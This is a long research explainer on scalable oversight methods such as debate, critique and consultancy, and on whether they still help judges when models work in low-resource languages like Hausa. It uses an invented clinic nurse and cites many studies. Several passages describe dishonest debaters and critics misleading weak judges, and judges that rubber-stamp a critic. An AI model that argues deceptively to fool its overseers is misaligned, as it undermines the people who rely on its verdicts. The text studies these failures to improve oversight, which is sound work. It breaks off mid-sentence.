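# Scalable Oversight When Judges and Models Work in Low-Resource Languages

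## Scalable oversight and low-resource languages: the basic ideas

Scalable oversight means methods that let a person, or a weaker AI model, supervise an AI system whose work they could not reliably check alone. In the best-known methods, models argue against each other, or criticise each other's answers, to help this person or weaker model judge the answers. Developers want these methods mainly for training, because language models learn partly from human ratings of their answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that these ratings will have to stay accurate even once models pass expert level. The methods could also help someone decide whether to act on an answer.

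Nearly all the experiments so far used English. In most other languages, models have far less text to learn from and tend to answer fewer factual questions correctly, reason less reliably and refuse requests differently. So it is an open question whether a debate between models still helps a person who reads it in one of those languages.

In an invented example, a nurse at a clinic in northern Nigeria speaks Hausa, the main language of the region. A tuberculosis patient has finished the first two months of treatment, and the nurse asks a language model, in Hausa, what the patient should take now and how much. The model recommends isoniazid and rifampicin, in three combined tablets a day, for four more months. The nurse remembers enough to check the drugs and the duration. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical answers in English and Hausa by Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues,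 describes the regimen that Nigeria's national programme prescribes, which is four drugs for two months and then isoniazid and rifampicin for four. The number of tablets is harder to check because it depends on the patient's weight and the dosing chart is missing. The reply would sound just as confident if the number were for a heavier patient.

A nurse who reads Hausa every day can judge an argument in Hausa as well as a nurse in London can judge one in English. But the models are worse in Hausa, and so is the material they give the Hausa-speaking nurse to judge.

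How much worse a model performs in a low-resource language depends on the model. Gabriel and colleagues asked six models matched questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the replies against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer down to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models of the kind a clinic could run without internet access averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The researchers conclude that "Hausa is not the obstacle". The study is small, with one frontier model and 128 replies, and the second scorer put the small models slightly above zero in Hausa. But both scorers found the same wide gap between the small models and the large one.

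### Judges, protocols and what counts as a gain

The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right. In the clinic, the judge is the nurse. In many experiments, a weaker language model, called an "automated judge", stands in for a person.

In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge may be able to question it. Experimenters often make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time; in "open" consultancy, it chooses which answer to defend. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, so the nurse is in one before anyone adds a protocol. The nurse can ask for an explanation, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. The explanation is useful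 for the claims the nurse can check, such as a weight band that the model attributes to the national chart.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing verdicts before the judge. One defends three tablets a day, and the other argues that three is wrong for this patient. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. It rests on the hope, drawn from game theory, that once each debater has settled on its best strategy against the other, that strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

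In critique, which is simpler than debate, one model points out faults in an answer and the judge decides what to make of them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a format between debate and critique, in which a "proposer" writes and defends an answer and a "critic" agrees or disagrees with it. They found that the judge has to verify the criticism rather than take it on trust. For the nurse, that means looking for the patient's weight in the file instead of just noting that a second model objected.

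The oversight gain is the judge's accuracy with a protocol minus the same judge's accuracy without it. If the nurse judges 60 of 100 answers correctly alone and 72 after reading debates, the gain is 12 percentage points. The gain can be negative if persuasive arguments lead the judge to abandon correct verdicts. Many papers instead report that debate beats consultancy. This is a weaker result, because a consultant assigned to the wrong side half the time may leave the judge less accurate than with no help. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested their judges without help, and debate had mixed results against that baseline.

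Studies differ in what they mean by judging "without the protocol". In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the unaided judge picks between two possible answers to a question, so guessing gives 50%. In Elasky and colleagues' baseline, which is closer to the clinic, the judge sees one proposed answer and has to call it right or wrong. Plain accuracy can mislead in that setup. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything scores 80% and catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores.

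The comparison also has to happen within each language. Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy from 70% to 80% in English and from 55% to 65% in Hausa. The Hausa verdicts are worse, but debate has helped just as much. If it raised accuracy in Hausa only from 55% to 56%, debate would have barely helped there. Accuracy is lower in Hausa than in English in both cases, so a low Hausa score alone doesn't show how much debate helped.

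Safety tuning is training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, did this for Hausa in two common stages. The model first learned to imitate good replies, then learned from pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the worse one. Before this training, the model "refused" all 500 harmful Hausa prompts, mostly because it could not write enough Hausa to give a harmful answer. An automated judge rated 96% of those refusals as poor Hausa, and the model was also little use on harmless questions.

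### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few datasets for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Researchers have not agreed on anything much sharper. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on languages that carry the label and found four different things behind it:

- social and political conditions, such as whether schools and government use the language
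- people and access, including native speakers, linguists and digital devices
- artifacts, meaning linguistic descriptions, datasets and software
- how much say a community has over the technology built for its language

The most common criterion was a shortage of data, most often labelled data, meaning examples that people have annotated for training and testing.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much digital support or online text it has. Nigatu and colleagues compare Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, with Cherokee. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and Cherokee about 2,000, yet the language catalogue Ethnologue ranks Cherokee higher for digital support. The Basque Wikipedia has about 500,000 articles and the Swahili one about 127,000, although Swahili has many times more speakers. Hausa is one of the larger languages in the world, with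 about 94 million speakers by one count and more than 200 million according to Lemofouet and colleagues. Yet Hausa and the other Nigerian languages examined in *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) have between ten and a thousand times fewer Wikipedia articles than high-resource languages with as many speakers.

The number of Wikipedia articles in a language can also be a poor guide to how well models handle it. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 articles, fewer than Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba, but models lose less accuracy in it than in the other three. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this to its English roots, which let models use their English to understand much of it.

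A language is low-resource because of outside factors, and its status can change. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) makes this point against the habit of treating "low resource" as an inherent property. The label is also very broad. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, counts over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource, which puts Hausa in the same group as languages with almost no digital text.

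### How African languages stand

In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) replace the two-way split with four levels. They first look at how much text is available. FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages for training models in languages other than English, holds over 4 billion documents. Russian accounts for 13.3% of them, French for about 7%, and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. Afrikaans has more text than Swahili in both FineWeb-2 and Wikipedia, although Swahili is the most widely spoken indigenous African language.

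They then sort the languages by how much text FineWeb-2 has in each one, how well Google's Gemini translates into it, how many people speak it, and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy.

| Readiness level | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo, Amharic, Zulu |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Bambara, Luganda |
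| Foundational support needed | all others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

The last level takes in every African language missing from FLORES-200, a standard translation test, apart from Nigerian Pidgin.

"Ready" here means ready for inclusion in AI safety tests, not that models are safe or competent in the language. Hausa is rated "fully ready", yet the small medical models fell to about zero in it. The criteria also mix different things. One is whether a country has a national AI policy, which reflects a government's plans but is very weak evidence of whether a model can explain a dose. Yoruba is in the top level even though its translation scores were about as low as those of Wolof, which is two levels lower. Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's low scores to known faults in the test data. They may be right, but that means the ranking relies partly on unreliable measurements.

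Their report dates from October 2026, but its scores are for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and older models. On seven tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 79.7 in English and 66.5 across the African languages.

Newer models have closed much of that gap, at least on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists each model's score on a translated general-knowledge test as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. In June 2026, an earlier version of the page listed the best model at about 80% in Yoruba and the weakest at 53%, though on a different translation of the test. The page has no figure for Hausa, and the test only requires choosing among four answers, which is easier than writing an argument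 that a nurse can follow and check.

Afolabi and colleagues did test Hausa, using questions that require a written answer. On official statistics about Nigeria, GPT-5.6 got 28 of 100 right in English and 29 in Hausa, while Claude Opus 5 got 28 and 21. Both models scored low in both languages, so much of the problem is that they never learned the facts. On the same questions about Britain and the United States, which models know more about, the average score across eight models fell from about 50% in English to 35% in Hausa. Most of that drop came from the weaker models.

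So which model the clinic can get matters a great deal to the nurse. A frontier model may handle Hausa nearly as well as English, but a small model on a laptop very likely will not. Gabriel and colleagues argue that clinics with poor internet access are the places most likely to depend on such a small model.

### From the model's knowledge to the nurse's verdict

Language can affect the nurse's verdict at several points, starting with the model's knowledge. The source language is the language in which the model learned a fact, here perhaps English, from an English dosing table. The target language is another language in which someone asks for that fact, here Hausa. The cross-lingual gap is the drop in accuracy from the source language to the target language. A model shows this gap if it gives the right number of tablets in English but the wrong number in Hausa, whereas a model that is wrong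 in both languages lacks the fact.

The model next either answers or declines. Safety tuning might lead it to decline a question about drug doses in Hausa that it would have answered in English, or to answer a dangerous one that it would have declined in English. If it does answer, it may first write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the final reply, in which it matches the patient's weight to a row of the table. That trace may be in English even when the reply is in Hausa, so the reasons the nurse reads may differ from the steps in the trace.

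A critic now has to find any fault in the answer and describe it precisely enough for the nurse to check. Debate and critique are supposed to correct earlier errors at this step. But the critic is often the same model that gave the answer, or a closely related one, and may have the same gaps in its knowledge. If neither model has learned the dosing table, they can debate at length in fluent Hausa without either giving the correct dose.

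If the argument is translated, the translation can drop a condition or change a drug name. Finally, the nurse reads the argument under time pressure and has to decide how much to trust it.

### Three ways to arrange the languages

Not every case passes through all of these points. It depends on who works in which language, and there are three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Models argue in | Judge reads | Main risk from language |
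|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works in Hausa | Hausa | Hausa | the models know, reason or criticise less well |
| English with translation | English | Hausa | the translation alters the argument |
| English throughout | English | English, as a second language | the judge misreads or misses something |

When everyone works in Hausa, reading is easiest for the nurse, who can question the models directly and doesn't depend on a translation. But this setup is also the hardest for the models to write in, and any weakness in their Hausa affects the answer, the defence and the criticism all at once.

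Having the models argue in English and translating the result lets them work in their strongest language. But the nurse then has to rely on a translator, usually another model, and cannot check the translation without knowing English. Any questions the nurse asks also have to be translated into English.

The third arrangement is realistic in Nigeria, where English is an official language and a nurse may well read it. The models perform at their best, and no translator is involved. This is the only arrangement in which the judge's own command of a language matters. The nurse keeps their medical knowledge but reads less well in English, and might also find it harder to spot a fluent but wrong argument in a second language.

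An experiment that measures the oversight gain has to use the same arrangement throughout. Suppose the nurse first judges answers in Hausa without a debate, and then judges again after a debate in English. If the second score is higher, the debate may have helped, or the model may have given a clearer answer in English. To tell which, the nurse would also have to judge the English answers without a debate.

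## When debate and critique help a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game between two models. Each model answers the same question, then the two take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so exposing the other's mistakes can help a model win. Training would repeat this game many times and reward the winner. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

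In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped too early could have picked the wrong place. But the judge only has to follow one line of argument until one debater has no reply left, without comparing every destination or hearing every argument.

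Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Suppose the judge can only run a quick check, H, on a question q. If a single model supplies a supporting statement x, the judge can settle any question for which some x makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent can then reply, some x must make the check true for every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every" to the condition. With perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can use the quick check to settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding the best move in many board games.

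For example, suppose Alice gives a false total for the number of primes below one million. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one must be false, and Bob picks a half whose count is false. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. To catch the false total, the judge only has to check the addition in each round and test whether that number is prime.

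The result assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who play perfectly, so Irving and colleagues treat it only as an analogy. In their one full experiment, which was small, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw six of the image's pixels. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them.

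The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Debate needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. The Hausa-speaking nurse has much the same problem without the dosing chart. If neither debater can produce the chart or another source the nurse trusts, the nurse can only compare two confident claims.

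The debaters also have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. The judge has to follow the argument and be willing to give up a false belief. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questioned whether truth keeps its advantage once the debate moves beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. Debating in a language the models handle poorly could interfere with several of these conditions. For example, a debater that knows the right dose but can't explain it clearly in Hausa may fail to refute a simple lie.

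### Early experiments in English

The first encouraging results came from questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and their judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also had models argue in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. But in both studies debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge passages from the hidden story. Kenton and colleagues tested automated judges on nine tasks and found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave little or no gain over the judge answering alone.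 Their weakest judge, the small model Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate whether or not information was hidden.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. They also found signs that large models can detect flaws that they don't mention in their critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the critic reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone. Reviewers declined 4% of tasks, typically because the task was broken or not in English.

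### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who can already see the whole problem. The critic in their format can agree with the proposer, so neither model has to defend a view it rejects. They tested five pairings, each with a stronger model as both proposer and critic and a weaker model as judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. A computer can mark the answers to both.

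| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain of debate over consultancy | Gain of one critique over the answer alone | Judge did its own check, without critique → with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 98% → 100% |
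| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 61% → 25% |

The gains are in points of macro-F1, and the last column covers only correct verdicts. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, and Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable.

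In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. For the nurse, that would mean accepting fewer wrong doses without turning down more correct ones.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals that followed, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. This suits a busy clinic, where reading one objection is more realistic than following a long exchange. The finding may not carry over to training, though. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned from an automated judge's verdicts. Adding a turn in which the first debater answered its critic helped more when the judge was weaker. With the weaker judge,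 the extra turn raised accuracy on the validation problems almost to the level that a stronger judge achieved without it.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. The first is that the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. In every pairing the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

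The judge also has to check whether the criticism is right. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised what the critic had written instead. It worked through the problem itself in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique.

The benefit of debate therefore depends on the gap in ability between critic and judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pairing a stronger judge, debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Debate scores stayed about the same, but the new judge needed less help. A nurse who knows the treatment well may likewise gain little from a critic, especially if the critic is worse at finding errors in Hausa.

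The experiment covered only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more, or whether both are just signs of a more capable pair of models. Small gains of up to about 3 to 5 points could also have gone undetected in the two unsuccessful pairings. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for questions like medical advice, where a computer can't mark the answer.

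In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and counted gains from debate in five of eight pairings. One of the five looks doubtful. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The consultant's defence lowered the judge's score, while debate left it about the same as with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, full debate gained more than three points in only four of the eight pairings.

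Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, objected in the comments that a critic who is free to agree is just part of a more elaborate grading system, and doesn't test what happens when a model tries to mislead the judge. I think this limits what the result shows, though a clinic might be happy with a better grading system.

The other objection was that macro-F1 could overstate debate's advantage, because it penalises judges who say yes too often, as judges in consultancy tend to. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which still showed gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original successes.

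### Checking the critic or just following it

A judge can write out a verification and still follow the critic. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critique came within 3 points of the critic's own score. In the later post, judges across three pairs of models got 78–90% of verdicts right when the critic was right, but only 47–56% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since a good critic mostly fails on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", although their prompt told it to check both sides.

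Telling a judge to be more sceptical can backfire. The original prompt told the judge in the larger Qwen pairing to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. In some of the debates that Elasky and colleagues read, the judge then made up counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected answers that both debaters had correctly accepted. Without those instructions, its score on the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.746.

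Limited access to the facts can also make a judge easier to fool. In a small experiment with Llama models, two debaters argued about invented continents, using a description that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another model a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about the description. With no questions, the dishonest debater fooled the larger judge in 1.9% of debates. The rate rose to 8.8% with one question and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five and zero with 20, though the 20-question result covers only 39 debates. A smaller judge did worse throughout, at 18.6% with no questions and 26.1% with two.

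The larger judge mostly went wrong when the fact-checking model rejected a true statement. The smaller judge tended to confirm a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trust the rest of the argument. A nurse could make the same mistake by confirming that the patient has tuberculosis and is on the right drugs, then accepting the wrong number of tablets.

Some judges may do better if the models try to settle their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their differences step by step. In tests with only one pair of models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. In Hausa, though, models that share a gap in their knowledge could agree on a wrong dose.

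### Human judges

The best recent evidence about people comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for which Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about which was true, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

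Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The debate result is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of the gain came from undoing false beliefs, and its final accuracy was only 7.6 points better than guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among small groups who had read the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. A clinic could copy the majority vote inexpensively by having a few nurses read the same debate separately and each give a verdict.

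The results for automated judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add. All three models are also well behind today's best. But Gemma's result fits what Kenton and colleagues found for its predecessor, and a clinic without internet access might have to rely on a judge of about that size.

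Carro and colleagues also had automated judges discuss their verdicts in panels. When all three judges were copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical judges could challenge the claim that lies are easier to refute than to sustain, though these judges were discussing a debate rather than competing in one.

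Carro and colleagues admitted only people whose first language was English to their human experiments. That makes sense for a study of English debates, but it excludes people like a Nigerian nurse who reads English as a second language. The task was also fairly simple, and no subject experts checked the statements.

### How a gain can disappear: an invented example

A short formula shows how the critic's skill and the judge's checking combine. Suppose the nurse has to call each answer right or wrong, and the critic gives its own verdict first. The critic is right with probability c. The nurse follows a right critic with probability v and a wrong critic with probability f. There are only two possible verdicts, so rejecting a wrong critic gives the right one:

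accuracy = cv + (1 − c)(1 − f)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Say the nurse judges 65% of answers correctly alone, in English or in Hausa.

| Case | c | v | f | Accuracy with the critic | Gain over 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 81% | +16 points |
| Hausa | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 64.5% | −0.5 points |
| Hausa, with the English critic's accuracy | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 70% | +5 points |
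| Hausa, with the nurse's English discrimination | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 77.5% | +12.5 points |

In English, the critic is right about 85 answers in 100, and the nurse follows it on about 72 of those. The nurse also rejects 9 of the critic's 15 wrong verdicts, for a total of about 81 correct. In Hausa, the critic is somewhat less accurate and its criticisms are less clear, so the nurse finds it harder to tell good ones from bad. Together these changes eliminate the whole gain, though none of them is very large.

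Here, restoring the nurse's ability to tell good criticism from bad helps more than restoring the critic's accuracy. Each extra point of critic accuracy adds only v + f − 1 points to the nurse's accuracy, or about a third of a point in the Hausa case. Other numbers could reverse that ranking. The values of f are at least plausible, since the judges in Elasky and colleagues' later post followed a wrong critic roughly 44–53% of the time.

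If the nurse accepts every verdict, v and f are both 1 and the accuracy is c. In the English case that is 85%, compared with 81% when the nurse checks the verdicts. Blind trust can therefore produce a large gain in accuracy, but it isn't oversight, because the nurse would never catch the critic's mistakes. An experiment has to report how judges do when the critic is wrong, as well as their overall accuracy.

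### A weak language may also hamper the liar

The Hausa case assumes that a wrong critic becomes more convincing, with f rising from 0.40 to 0.60. But f could fall instead, because a model that argues badly in Hausa may also be worse at misleading, and a nurse may be quicker to doubt an awkward or vague objection. If f stayed at 0.40 while c and v fell as before, the nurse's accuracy would be 70.5%, still a gain of 5.5 points.

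Research on persuasion in English gives some support to both possibilities. Khan and colleagues found that as debaters became more persuasive, those defending the right answer gained more than those defending the wrong one. Poor Hausa could shrink this advantage for the honest side. Kenton and colleagues also found that the honest side had an advantage, but it did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 46% of the judges' errors involved an honest debater who missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Debaters might miss these more often in a language they are weak in.

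Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, so a consultant that argues clumsily in Hausa could do less harm than one that argues fluently in English. Debate's lead over consultancy might then shrink even if debate worked as well in Hausa as in English.

The two debaters may also need different amounts of Hausa. "Three tablets is correct" is short and easy to write. To refute it, the other debater has to explain which weight band the patient falls in and what the chart gives for that band, clearly enough for the nurse to check.

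## Facts that change with the language of the question

A debater can refute a wrong dose only if it can give the right one, and a model that can give a fact in one language may not be able to in another. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered in English that the Bahmani Sultanate, a medieval Indian kingdom, dates from 1347. In Marathi, a major language of western India, it answered 1431.

*Better To Ask in English?* (Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues, 2025) put the same 200 questions, mostly about India, to several models in English and 19 Indic languages, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, scored 3.69 in English, 3.42 in Marathi and 2.69 in Bengali, so asking about India in an Indian language didn't help it. GPT-4o did slightly better in Hindi than in English. These models date from 2024, but *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared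 30 models on the same trivia in six languages and still found uneven results among the larger ones.

One answer in each language isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4o gives 1431 every time someone asks in Marathi or a different wrong year each time. The difference matters for oversight because repeating the question can expose a mistake that varies, but not one that stays the same.

### Measuring consistency

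The simplest measure is accuracy on parallel questions, meaning the same questions translated into each language. The cross-lingual gap is a difference between two such accuracies. But two languages with equal accuracy may still get different questions right, so researchers also measure how often the answers agree. Here are two invented models, each answering 100 questions about drug doses in English and Hausa:

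| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 50 | 20 |
| Right only in English | 25 | 5 |
| Right only in Hausa | 5 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer in both | 12 | 70 |
| Different wrong answers | 8 | 5 |
| **Accuracy in English / Hausa** | 75% / 55% | 25% / 20% |
| **Agreement between languages** | 62% | 90% |
| **Right English answers also right in Hausa** | 67% | 80% |

Model B gives the same answer across languages far more often, but mostly because it repeats its mistakes. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids rewarding repeated mistakes by using the measure in the last row, which includes only claims that the model gets right in English. Model B still scores higher on that measure because it has few correct English answers that could become wrong in another language. Neither measure of consistency is very informative unless accuracy is reported with it.

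In medicine, too, answers that differ between languages aren't always mistakes. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that some researchers expect the same answer in every language, while others want answers that fit local practice. A model might reasonably assume Nigerian guidelines when the question is in Hausa and another country's when it is in English. To compare the two answers fairly, the nurse would have to name the guideline and the patient's weight in both questions.

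A third measure compares answer distributions, meaning how often a model gives each answer when asked the same question many times. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare these distributions for four models in six languages. This distance is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. It averaged 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Answers varied little between languages for capitals but a lot for people's occupations, which often have several valid answers.

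### ECLeKTic: facts from a single language

If a model answers correctly in both German and Hindi, it may have learned the fact in one language and transferred it to the other, or it may have learned it separately in both. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLEKTIC* to separate these cases. For each of 12 languages, they sampled Wikipedia articles with no counterpart in the other 11. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the start of each article, and human annotators checked these and their translations into the other languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who has an article only in the German Wikipedia.

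The test, usually written ECLeKTic, has 384 questions, or 4,608 counting each language version separately. Its overall score counts an answer only when the model is right in both the source and target languages. Its transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language. In early 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 41.6% overall and 65.0% on transfer.

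The test assumes that if Wikipedia has no article on a topic in a given language, a model has seen little about the topic in that language. This is only roughly true, since a fact can appear elsewhere on the web.

When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant article in another language, its overall score on the test rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, which is encouraging for the clinic. The model could use a foreign-language text well and mostly struggled to recall the fact without one. If the same is true in Hausa, which the test doesn't cover, a model given an English dosing chart could answer the nurse far more reliably than one working from memory.

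The transfer score can be low even when a model has no cross-lingual gap. If a model gets a question right half the time in every language, then when it happens to be right in German, it has only a 50% chance of also being right in Hindi. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, therefore asked each question ten times and compared how often a model was right in the source and target languages. The transfer score rises from 53.5% for gpt-oss-20B to 61% for the larger gpt-oss-120B. But at any given success rate in the source language, the two models did about equally well in the target language, so the larger model scored higher because it was right more often in the source language.

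Bajpai and colleagues found clear progress across 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. They consider transfer nearly solved on one mathematics test and one multiple-choice test, but not on ECLeKTic.

### Scattered errors and systematic errors

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper first released in October and later revised, examines what kind of errors make up the gap. Its main example is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers 1992 when asked in Hindi but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew.

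One possible explanation is that the model can't retrieve the fact when asked in Hebrew, so its answers could fall almost anywhere or cluster around another year. Piratla and colleagues call this biased error. Another is that the model can retrieve the fact but with less confidence, so its answers scatter around 1992, which they call unbiased error. In repeated tests at the default setting, Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years, which points to the second explanation.

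"Unbiased" here means centred on the answer in the source language, whether or not that answer is true. If the model wrongly answered 1980 in Hindi and its Hebrew answers scattered around 1980, the Hebrew answers would still count as unbiased.

#### The mixture model

Piratla and colleagues describe the two cases mathematically. They imagine that the model gives each possible answer a score, and that a higher score makes an answer come up more often. Write the scores in the source language as α_s·z_s, where z_s says how the answers compare and α_s says how strongly the model favours the best one. In the target language:

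- with probability π, the scores are α_t·z_s, so the model has the same favourite answer but usually favours it less strongly (unbiased error)
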